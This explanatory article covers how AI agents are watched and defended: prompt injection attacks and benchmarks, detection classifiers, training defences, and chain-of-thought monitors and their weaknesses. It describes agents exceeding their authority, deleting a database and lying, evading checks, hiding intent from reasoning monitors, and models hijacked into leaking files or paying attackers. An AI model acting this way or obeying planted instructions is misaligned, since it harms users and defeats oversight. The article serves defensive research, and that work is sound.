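# Monitoring AI agents through their tool calls rather than their text

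## What can be watched while an AI agent works?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly picks an action and reads the result until it has finished its task. People use agents to sort email, write and run code, book travel and pay bills. An agent that goes wrong may delete a database or send a confidential file to the wrong person, so whoever runs it needs a way to notice the problem, ideally before it does harm.

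An overseer can watch an agent's text, meaning the prompts and documents it takes in and the reasoning it writes while deciding what to do. The overseer can also watch its conduct, meaning the functions it asks to run, the files and network addresses it can reach, and the data that goes into each request. Many deployments watch both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, alongside ordinary security and network monitoring. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release. It is still unclear which kind of check more reliably catches an agent that an attacker has turned against its user, and how much each check reduces the useful work the agent can do.

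### From request to action

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 78 papers and divides the agent's loop into six steps.

1. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user.
2. In some designs it fetches background material from a database.
3. It may reason in writing about what to do next. Researchers also call this written reasoning the chain of thought.
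4. It produces a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments: `send_email`, say, with an address, a subject and an attachment.
5. Ordinary software outside the model runs the function.
6. The tool result, which may be a web page, a file or the output of a command, goes back into the text the model works from, and the agent returns to step 2.

The useful point for oversight is between steps 4 and 5. The model only writes a request, and other code sends the email, so a program can first inspect the call and refuse it.

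Step 6 causes trouble because of how an agent stores its input. A conventional program has separate channels for different kinds of input, but an agent keeps everything in one running text, its context. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the body of a stranger's email follow one another there, with only textual markers between them. Wang and colleagues count the developer's and user's prompts as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieval databases and training data as partly trusted. The model doesn't enforce these distinctions. It processes the context as a single sequence, in which a sentence from an email can look very much like one from the user.

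### Prompt injection

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could remotely steer someone else's language model by planting instructions in material it was likely to retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. Early work on manipulating language models had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues named the technique indirect prompt injection and compared a model processing untrusted text to a computer running untrusted code. One of their targets was Bing's chat assistant, which could read the page open in a user's browser and followed text on that page that the user could not see. They also observed that an attacker might only need to state a goal, since a capable model can work out the steps.

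Most writers now simply call instructions planted in untrusted content "prompt injection". Untrusted content is any text the agent reads that neither its user nor its operator wrote or vouched for. Goal hijacking occurs when the agent follows these instructions and pursues the attacker's goal instead of its user's. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 30 described attacks on the system's integrity, mostly by hijacking goals or actions.

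Attackers have also tried this outside the laboratory. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The damage done by such text is harder to establish. In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications for the third year running. Yet recorded incidents are relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says that experts and the incident record agree most clearly on a different entry, excessive agency, which is the risk of giving an agent real tools and permissions.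 Prompt injection seems to rank first more because of practitioners' judgement than because of recorded losses.

### Hijacked, overreaching or pursuing its own aim

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced OWASP's separate list for agents, whose first entry is "Agent Goal Hijack". *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates this entry with a variant of EchoLeak, a real exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends a company an email with an instruction buried in it. When an employee later asks the assistant to summarise the thread, it instead sends the earlier messages and their attachments outside the company, even though the employee has not clicked on anything.

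Agents also exceed their instructions when no attacker is involved. UK AISI once accidentally misconfigured a test of hacking skill so that it had no solution. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. It set off a security alert but did no damage. This was unauthorised initiative, because the model was still trying to do well at its assigned task but used means nobody had allowed. The OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 are another example.

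OWASP's tenth entry, "Rogue Agents", comes closest to describing a model that pursues its own aim against both its user and its developer. The category is broader than that, since Sotiropoulos lists repeated injections among its causes. His example is a coding agent at Replit that invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then, in the chief executive's words, "hid it and lied about it". That account does not show whether the agent had an aim of its own, because a mistake followed by a false report would look the same from outside.

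These distinctions matter because each kind of departure leaves different evidence. A filter on the agent's inputs might find the planted text that begins a hijack, but when an agent takes unauthorised initiative, there is no planted text to find. A model with its own aim has a reason to keep that aim out of its written reasoning, while an agent that has mistaken planted text for part of its job does not. Researchers nonetheless tend to test a monitor on one kind of case, and readers assume it can handle the others. Some experiments imitate a scheming model by instructing a model to do a harmless main task and a secret harmful one, then check whether a monitor notices. *StepGuard* (2026) describes the benchmark AgentHarm as giving agents openly malicious tasks, so the malice there comes from the user. A good score on either kind of test is little evidence of how the monitor would handle an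 email containing planted instructions.

### Ana's file

An example adapted from the paper on CaMeL (an agent design that fixes its plan before reading untrusted content) shows what can be observed. Ana asks her AI assistant to read the notes of a meeting and send Bob the file he asked for. According to the notes, Bob wants the budget spreadsheet. Someone has also planted an instruction in the notes to send the file to a stranger's address.

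A check on what the agent reads can detect the planted line as soon as the assistant opens the notes and before it decides anything, which is earlier than any other check can. But it detects only an attempted attack, which the model may well ignore. It also can't remove everything in the notes that resembles a request, because Ana's task depends on Bob's request for a file, and only the notes identify that file. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, and found that existing defences and benchmarks largely overlook them.

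A reasoning monitor reads the assistant's written reasoning. The assistant might write that the notes direct it to a new address, which gives the monitor an explanation along with the act, or it might write only that it will now send the file. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, recommends watching written reasoning for an intent to misbehave, but acknowledges that this will miss some misbehaviour. Looking for intent can miss hijacking, because an assistant that takes the planted line for a genuine part of the notes has no bad intent to write down.

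Then the assistant asks to act. Its tool call names a function, a file and a recipient. The form of the call is normal, and the same call with Bob's address would be exactly what Ana wanted. A check at this point needs more information, such as Ana's request, Bob's real address, or the fact that the address in the call came from the notes. An action-only monitor receives tool calls without the agent's written reasoning, but studies differ on what else they give it. Its task is much easier if it has Ana's request as well as the call.

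Last, the machine carries out the call. In this case, a mail server accepts the file and delivers it. For an email, the call shows nearly everything that happens. For a command that runs a script, the call may show little more than the script's name, while the operating system can record which files the script opened and which addresses it contacted. These records do not depend on what the agent wrote about itself, but they can arrive too late, when the stranger already has the spreadsheet.

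### Detecting the hijack, preventing the harm

Suppose Ana's company lets the assistant send files only to colleagues. This rule prevents the leak to the stranger even if nobody ever detects the planted line in the notes. If the company instead relies on a monitor that reads the day's log each evening, the monitor may detect the hijack with complete confidence, but only hours after the file went out.

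UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) states that monitoring prevents harm when it detects worrying behaviour and triggers an automatic safeguard or a human review. This works if the trigger comes before the irreversible step, so the tool call has to be held while the monitor assesses it. Sotiropoulos also divides the available measures into prevention and detection. He counts strict limits on tools, sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what an agent can reach) and approval of individual actions as prevention, and watching for behavioural drift, unexpected tool use and new communication partners as detection.

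OWASP's recent advice leans towards prevention. Steve Wilson, who founded its list for language-model applications, argues in the 2026 announcement for assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and for putting enforceable controls on what it can reach and do. The advice is sound but incomplete. Ending a hijack also requires detecting it, because a rule that blocks one call without raising an alert leaves the hijacked assistant running, with the planted line still in its context and other tools still available.

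### Four measures

Say an assistant makes 1,000 tool calls in a week, 20 of them harmful. A monitor blocks 18 of the 20, along with 49 of the 980 harmless calls. Its miss rate, the share of harmful actions it lets through, is 2 in 20, or 10%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks, is 49 in 980, or 5%. (Many papers call these the false-negative and false-positive rates.)

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor blocked 67 calls, of which only 18 were harmful. Nearly three in four alarms were therefore false, and that share rises as attacks get rarer. False alarms also add up over long tasks. If each call in a harmless ten-call task has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of such tasks will have at least one. The miss rate is hard to measure because nobody can count harmful actions that nobody noticed. When UK AISI built a monitor for cheating in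 its evaluations, it estimated the miss rate on examples that people had identified by hand, and treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

Attack success rate is the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal. If an attacker plants 100 injections and the agent follows 30, a monitor with a 10% miss rate stops 27 of those, and the attack success rate is 3%. If the same monitor is used with a more susceptible model that follows 60, the rate doubles to 6%. A low rate can therefore result from a good monitor, a resistant model or weak attacks, and only a comparison with the monitor switched off can separate them.

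Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that an agent still completes with a defence in place. If an assistant finishes 45 of 50 tasks without a monitor and 40 with one, its utility is 80%, ten percentage points below its unmonitored completion rate. Attack success rates mean little unless utility is reported too, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero.

### AgentDojo

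Researchers often take both figures from the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four workplaces, fills them with dummy data and gives the agent a total of 74 working tools. Within each workplace, it pairs every user task with every injected task, which yields 629 test cases.

| Environment | User tasks | Injected tasks | Pairs | Example of an injected task |
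|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, cloud drive) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Send a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

Each simulated workplace has slots where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an incoming email. The benchmark puts the injection in a slot that the agent will read while doing the user's task. Afterwards, code inspects the state of the environment to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language-model judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

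They report three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it solves the user's task without adversarial side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker fully achieves their goal. If Ana's assistant sent the spreadsheet to both Bob and the stranger, the attack would count as a success and Ana's task would not count towards utility under attack.

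The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the injected task in full. One injected travel task required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details. OpenAI's GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so the benchmark recorded an attack success rate of 0%.

The mix of tasks also favours some defences. In many pairs, the user only needs the agent to read something while the attacker needs it to send or change something, so withholding the tools the user's task doesn't need stops many attacks. In 17% of the pairs, the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack, which makes these cases, like Ana's, harder to defend. Wang and colleagues add that benchmarks of this kind mostly use tasks that the user's prompt specifies completely, which makes any defence that works by ignoring what the agent reads look better than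 it is. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* uses alongside AgentDojo, includes helpful third-party instructions for the agent to follow.

The scores in the 2024 AgentDojo paper are for models that newer ones have long since replaced, but the benchmark is still in use. *StepGuard* places a guard model just before tool execution and uses AgentDojo to measure attack success and utility. The benchmark has also grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairs. Two papers that report "AgentDojo" results may therefore have used different cases, attacks and models, so the safest comparisons are between defences that one team tested side by side.

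## Can planted instructions be caught in what the agent reads?

A defence at the input works on a tool result before the agent acts on it. In Ana's case, it would work on the meeting notes when the file-reading tool returns them. Software can search the notes for suspicious phrases or score them with a trained classifier, and withhold them if they look dangerous. It can also pass them to the model marked as data rather than instructions. A developer can instead train the model itself to ignore instructions in tool results.

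### Searching for known phrases

The simplest filter checks each tool result against a list of regular expressions, which are patterns that match particular strings of characters, and blocks or flags any match. One pattern might match the word "ignore" followed closely by "previous instructions". The filter needs no language model, and anyone can see why it raised an alarm.

Munirathinam built the open-source detector prompt-shield and, in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), tested its pattern-matching part on 8,276 attack prompts from three collections that were not used to design it. It missed 36%, 45% and 15% of the attacks in the three collections, and wrongly flagged 0.9% of 339 harmless prompts. The misses were concentrated among subtler indirect injections that didn't openly tell the model to discard its instructions. The patterns caught only 35% to 45% of these, compared with about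 92% of the prompts that did. The line in Ana's notes is one of the subtler kind, because it only asks for a file to be sent to an address.

### Scoring text with a classifier

Instead of the list, a classifier uses a small language model trained on labelled examples. It scores each tool result from 0 to 1 for how likely the text is to contain an injection. If the score passes a threshold, the system drops the text or stops the task and asks a person. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

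In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 released detectors on what agents' tools return. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks, without a language model, and recorded the outputs. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the same calls, and labeled any output that changed as injected. The study did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and added BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. The miss rates below are for thresholds that give a 1% false-alarm rate on each test set. The last column uses each detector's default threshold.

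| Detector | Missed, AgentDojo | Missed, τ-bench | Missed, BIPIA | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 17.8% | 0.0% | 62.3% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 30.6% | 42.1% | 89.6% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 27.8% | 84.8% | 96.0% | 17.5% |
| PIGuard | 97.9% | 47.3% | 4.9% | 59.8% |

PIGuard was the best of the 15 on BIPIA and nearly useless on AgentDojo. Liu found the likely reason in its training data, which contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught those 53 no more often than the nine that were not in the data (52.1% against 55.8%). It seems to have learned how a certain kind of document looks with an attack in it, which did not help it detect attacks in a shop's product records. Even the table's better figures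 overstate how well the detectors work, because Liu used fixed attacks and set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used to measure false alarms.

False alarms can be hard to predict. When a banking tool returned the message "Password updated.", PIGuard gave it a score of 1.00. In Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), ProtectAI's classifier caught 8% of indirect injections with a 4.2% false-alarm rate, while Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. A general-purpose model can do the scoring instead, but its results depend heavily on how the operator words the prompt. Across four versions of the prompt, Fomin's model judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections. The false-alarm rate was 1.4% for the version that caught the fewest and 18.9% for the one that caught the most.

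### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting doesn't try to decide whether a text is an attack. It shows the model which text came from outside. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three ways to do this:

- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the untrusted text.
- Datamarking runs a symbol through all of it, so that "In this manner" becomes "In^this^manner".
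- Encoding converts it into a scheme such as base64, which a capable model can decode as it reads.

In each case the system prompt includes an explanation of the mark and an instruction never to obey marked text. With datamarking, attack success against GPT-3.5 on a summarising task fell from around 50% to about 3%. That result is now mostly of historical interest because the model is obsolete and the planted instructions were only to reply with a keyword.

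Google's researchers later tried spotlighting on emails for Gemini, inserting a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking up the planted text's tokens, the chunks of characters in which a model reads. If so, the protection came more from making the instruction harder to recognise than from the model's understanding of where the text came from. Spotlighting withholds nothing, so it has no false alarms in the usual sense, but the model may read the text less well. GPT-3.5 did much worse on encoded documents, although GPT-4 mostly handled them well.

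### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

Databases once had a similar weakness. Programs sent them commands and data mixed in a single string, so attackers could write data that the database ran as commands. The lasting fix was to send the two separately. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *StruQ*. Ordinary software puts reserved separators between the trusted prompt and the untrusted data, and deletes any imitations of them from the data. They then fine-tuned a model to ignore instructions in the data, using examples with an extra instruction placed there.

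StruQ's training shows the model only the right answer. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, also showed it the wrong one. For each input x that contains an injection, the training set has an answer y₊ to the user's instruction and an answer y₋ to the planted one. StruQ minimises −log p(y₊|x), which makes the right answer more probable. SecAlign minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

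Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, β is a constant that scales the comparison, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to prefer y₊ over y₋ more strongly than the original did. The training happens before deployment, so the defence adds no delay when the agent runs.

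The early reports described little loss of usefulness, but they had not tested large models on agents' tasks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B, and the model's utility on AgentDojo fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training examples had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, and the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent's prompt may well be the user's request. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data and trains on the original model's own answers.

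With those changes, attack success against Llama-3.3-70B fell from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on the InjecAgent benchmark. Utility on AgentDojo rose to 84.5%, but this gain was specific to Llama, which had often got stuck repeating tool calls or failed to make one. Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, shows a more typical tradeoff. Its attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, and its utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

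### Whether a sentence is an attack depends on the task

Hines and colleagues point out that "Please transfer fifty dollars to account number 54321" is a normal request from a user but an attack if it appears in a web page. Instructions in tool results can also be useful. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant whose grammar checker advises it to simplify complex sentences. A detector that flags every instruction would block the advice that the assistant called the tool to get.

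*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested classifiers on 4,200 pairs of business emails, written for the test, that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply. In the other, it said that an automated reply would be fine. Given one email of each kind, Prompt Guard 2 would give the higher score to the one claiming authority about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test is hard for a classifier that sees only the email, and would be for an assistant's email filter, because nothing in the email shows whether the claim is true.

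Training did not help here either. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B replied to about half of the emails, and a SecAlign-trained version replied to more than 85%. On a separate set of 4,300 cruder injections, neither model sent anything. But when told to report suspicious content, the original model flagged 89.8% of the injections and the SecAlign version only 54.6%. A model that has learned to disregard planted text may also stop mentioning it, leaving the attack unnoticed.

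One way to improve a detector is to let it see the user's request. AlignSentinel does this with a small classifier that uses the model's attention values, which measure how strongly each token of the tool result draws on each token of the request. The classifier decides whether the result contains an instruction that conflicts with the task, one that supports it, or no instruction. On Jia and colleagues' own benchmark, the better version missed 2% to 3% of injections in tool results, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Prompt Guard 2 missed 70% to 100%, depending on the subject area. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples, so Liu's warning about familiar material applies, although AlignSentinel also made almost no errors on tool results from a separate benchmark. Liu's results for this approach were weaker, with two general-purpose models that saw the request missing 22% to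 46% of injections in the two agent benchmarks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Seeing the request helps less in Ana's case, because a line in the notes about where to send Bob's file is on topic. If the line claims to correct Bob's address, the only thing wrong with it is that it is false. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares catching such lines to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can solve this, because a rule that rejects all such claims will also reject true ones. Their argument holds as long as the agent can't verify the claim. Ana's address book could show whether the correction is true, but a filter that reads only the notes can't check it.

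An attacker can also word planted instructions in endless ways and needs only one to work. Munirathinam's review of earlier studies indicates that most published defences let through far more attacks when testers adapt to the defence than they do on fixed benchmarks. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

The newest models are much harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Training may explain only part of results like these. VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attempts to hijack Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded without additional safeguards, and 0.5% with them.

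### The case for screening early

If a classifier withholds Ana's notes, the stranger's address never enters the assistant's context, so no later step can use it. A check on tool calls can act only after the assistant has changed its plan, and some hijacks never lead to a suspicious call. BIPIA includes planted instructions that alter how the assistant answers its user. If the notes led Ana's assistant to misreport the meeting to her, a monitor of tool calls would have nothing to inspect.

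Screening can also be very fast. In *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a defence for browser agents, a first filter on the user's own computer took about 0.06 milliseconds and blocked 13.1% of the samples, leaving the rest to slower checks. A sanitiser, which uses a language model to clean each tool result, takes longer but can still run faster than a redesigned agent such as CaMeL. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a sanitiser reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 0.02% with GPT-4o. On two of the benchmark's workplaces, it finished in 3,348 seconds, while CaMeL took 8,417.

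That speed is less useful if the sanitiser removes something the task needs. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested six injection defences on agents that work in a command-line terminal, where the text they read includes both useful cues and irrelevant instructions. All six made the agents less likely to follow the irrelevant instructions, but the sanitisers also made them use fewer of the cues and complete fewer tasks. Bob's request for the budget spreadsheet is one such cue. If a sanitiser removes it along with the planted line, or a classifier withholds the notes altogether, the attack fails but Bob doesn't get the spreadsheet.

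A trained model is more likely to keep Bob's request, because it can read an instruction as information without carrying it out. The Meta-SecAlign version of Llama correctly paraphrased commands 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original, which tended to obey them. But Chen and colleagues say their method offers no protection when the agent itself must work out which part of its input to follow, as Ana's request requires her assistant to do.

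## What does the agent's written reasoning reveal?

If no filter catches the planted line and Ana's assistant reads it, the next evidence of the line's effect is what the assistant writes while deciding what to do. A reasoning monitor reads that text, and can do so before the tool call runs.

### How a reasoning monitor works

The monitor is normally a second language model with its own prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, compares monitors that receive different information. One receives the agent's inputs and written reasoning. An action-only monitor receives the inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results. The full-context monitor, which OpenAI uses in practice, receives both the reasoning and the actions.

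The prompt specifies what the monitor should look for, and has to describe the task well enough to separate what is allowed from what is not. In one of OpenAI's tests, the agent was supposed to break into an authorised target, but a nearby internal service, planted as bait, was off limits. A monitor then searched the agent's reasoning for signs that it had recognised the bait. The monitor's prompt described both systems and stated that knowing only that this was a test did not count as recognising the bait.

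The monitor returns a score, and the operator chooses the score that triggers a response. OpenAI's scale runs from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 is behaviour that seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with simulated tools, and 34 of GPT-6 Astra's responses reached level 3 or higher. About 7,400 more (13.6%) reached level 1 or 2. A team that reviewed every flagged response would therefore have had more than 200 times as many to read as a team that reviewed only those at level 3 or higher.

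After the monitor raises a flag, the system can block the action, replace it with a safer one or pass the case on for closer review. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the joint paper that recommended watching for intent, notes that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the agent can easily try again. When GPT-6 Astra works inside OpenAI, the monitor alerts people who can stop the job.

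### Why reasoning can give a hijack away

Models that misbehave often write down what they are doing. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that models planning to cheat on a task would write "Let's hack". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives an example closer to Ana's: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A log of tool calls would show the transfer but not the reason for it. Agents also write their reasoning before they act, so a monitor may see a plan several steps before the harmful call.

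Monitors can catch much more when they see an agent's reasoning. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, let monitors see GPT-5's reasoning, their detection rate for its secret side tasks rose by over 50 percentage points. The gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much smaller, which may be partly because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but had no access to the reasoning of that model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that rents a model may also lack access to its reasoning.

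One reason to expect useful information in an agent's written reasoning is that hard tasks require the model to reason in text. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, produces text one token at a time. For each token, information passes through a fixed number of layers, and it can return from a later layer to an earlier one only through the tokens the model has written. A calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers allow must therefore pass through the text. The written reasoning serves as working memory, and people can usually follow it because the model learned to write from human language.

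The other reason is that models tend to explain themselves even when they could do the task silently. This habit is weaker protection than necessity, since training or circumstances can change it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the success of reasoning monitors so far comes from necessity and how much from habit. The difference matters for hijacking because an agent needs almost no reasoning to send a file to the wrong address, so a monitor would be relying mostly on habit.

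### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among the company's most powerful models. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and written reasoning. It covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from unusual or local set-ups. People reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes.

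The monitor detected agents disguising commands to get past other checks, calling other copies of themselves to avoid a restriction, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage or scheming. Most of the observed behaviour looked like agents trying too hard to finish the user's task, which is unauthorised initiative rather than hijacking.

In one case that was harder to classify, an automated process had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began replying with instructions designed to take over whatever was asking. OpenAI's staff had the full record but still had to infer the motive, and they thought the behavior looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack.

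The monitor also flagged everything that OpenAI employees had reported independently, along with cases they had not. That is encouraging, but it doesn't give a miss rate, because both the employees and the monitor could miss a failure that is hard to notice. The comparison also did not include anyone deliberately trying to evade the monitor.

A model that monitors a copy of itself might share the copy's faults or protect it. To reduce this risk, OpenAI runs several monitors, including older models, over each record. By September it had extended monitoring to all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use, including use by outside customers, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

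### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete account of how it reached its answer. Researchers call an account faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Monitoring requires less than this. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, ask whether a monitor can predict a particular property of the agent's behaviour from its reasoning. For example, an agent doing long multiplication may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow it. The monitor fails if the relevant information is missing or in a form it can't interpret.

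To find out whether something important is missing, researchers can change the cause and see whether the reasoning reveals it. Suppose a hint pushes a model towards a certain wrong answer. Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with such a change and 30 times without it, and estimate its effect as

effect = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ is the share of runs with the hint that give the wrong answer, and p₀ is the share without it. If p₁ is 60% and p₀ is 10%, the effect is 50 percentage points, so the hint accounts for about five in six of the wrong answers given with it. A monitor that reads the reasoning from those runs should be able to detect the hint's influence.

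These measurements are easy to get wrong. If a hint has no effect, about half of the estimates of its effect will still be positive by chance, and the monitor will appear to miss an effect that didn't exist. Guan and colleagues found that this explained an apparent fall in monitorability during one of OpenAI's training runs. They now use some of the test runs to decide whether a hint had an effect and the rest to measure how well the monitor detects it.

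Most tests of faithfulness use simple questions and answers, so they provide little evidence about agents. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put several models in simulations where they could attack a person who had nothing to do with their task. In the runs where a model attacked, its reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. In the other runs, the models may not have considered the harm, or they may have considered it without writing it down. Either way, a monitor reading the reasoning for signs that an agent was knowingly doing harm would have found little in those runs.

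### Training that grades the reasoning

Developers can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence by grading it during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Grading only the result puts little pressure on the reasoning to look good, but if the grader also scores the reasoning, the model can learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. OpenAI found in 2025 that models under strong supervision of this kind can learn to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave. It adopted a policy against grading reasoning directly.

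In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this policy. It discovered through a new automated check that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. OpenAI found that this access had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It concluded there was no clear damage, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

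Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment by an AI safety organisation, mostly agrees. It estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the added concern about deploying these models. The remaining worry is about rare but important statements. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader was used in 1.5% of training attempts. If the model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, the model might learn to stop mentioning it while the general measure of monitorability stayed the same. Redwood puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%.

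Redwood adds that when such a model took a damaging action, its reasoning would probably still reveal it. Monitors would mainly lose evidence about the model's underlying goals. The accident is therefore less worrying when an attacker hijacks the model and supplies the goal than when the model has a goal of its own.

Anthropic has made the same mistake, exposing reasoning to graders in 8% of the training episodes for three models. Training can also affect reasoning that graders never see. Developers train new models on the outputs of old ones, which can pass on bad habits, and rewarding a model for presentable answers can make its reasoning more presentable too.

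### More control, and less need to write

For some time, models seemed unable to hide much in their reasoning even when asked. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published before GPT-5.4, tested their control over it on more than 13,000 tasks. Each paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Across 13 models, the share of attempts that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often kept failing even after they noticed. More training and longer reasoning both reduced their control.

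That reassurance did not last. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Forkast, a news site. When testers prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor reading only its reasoning caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for its predecessor. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not grade the reasoning to any significant extent this time, and is still looking for the cause.

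UK AISI sees the same trend across developers. In its December 2026 report, Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of these properties is that models need to write out their working. The Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model the institute tested could solve problems that would take about six minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, and the model answers far faster.

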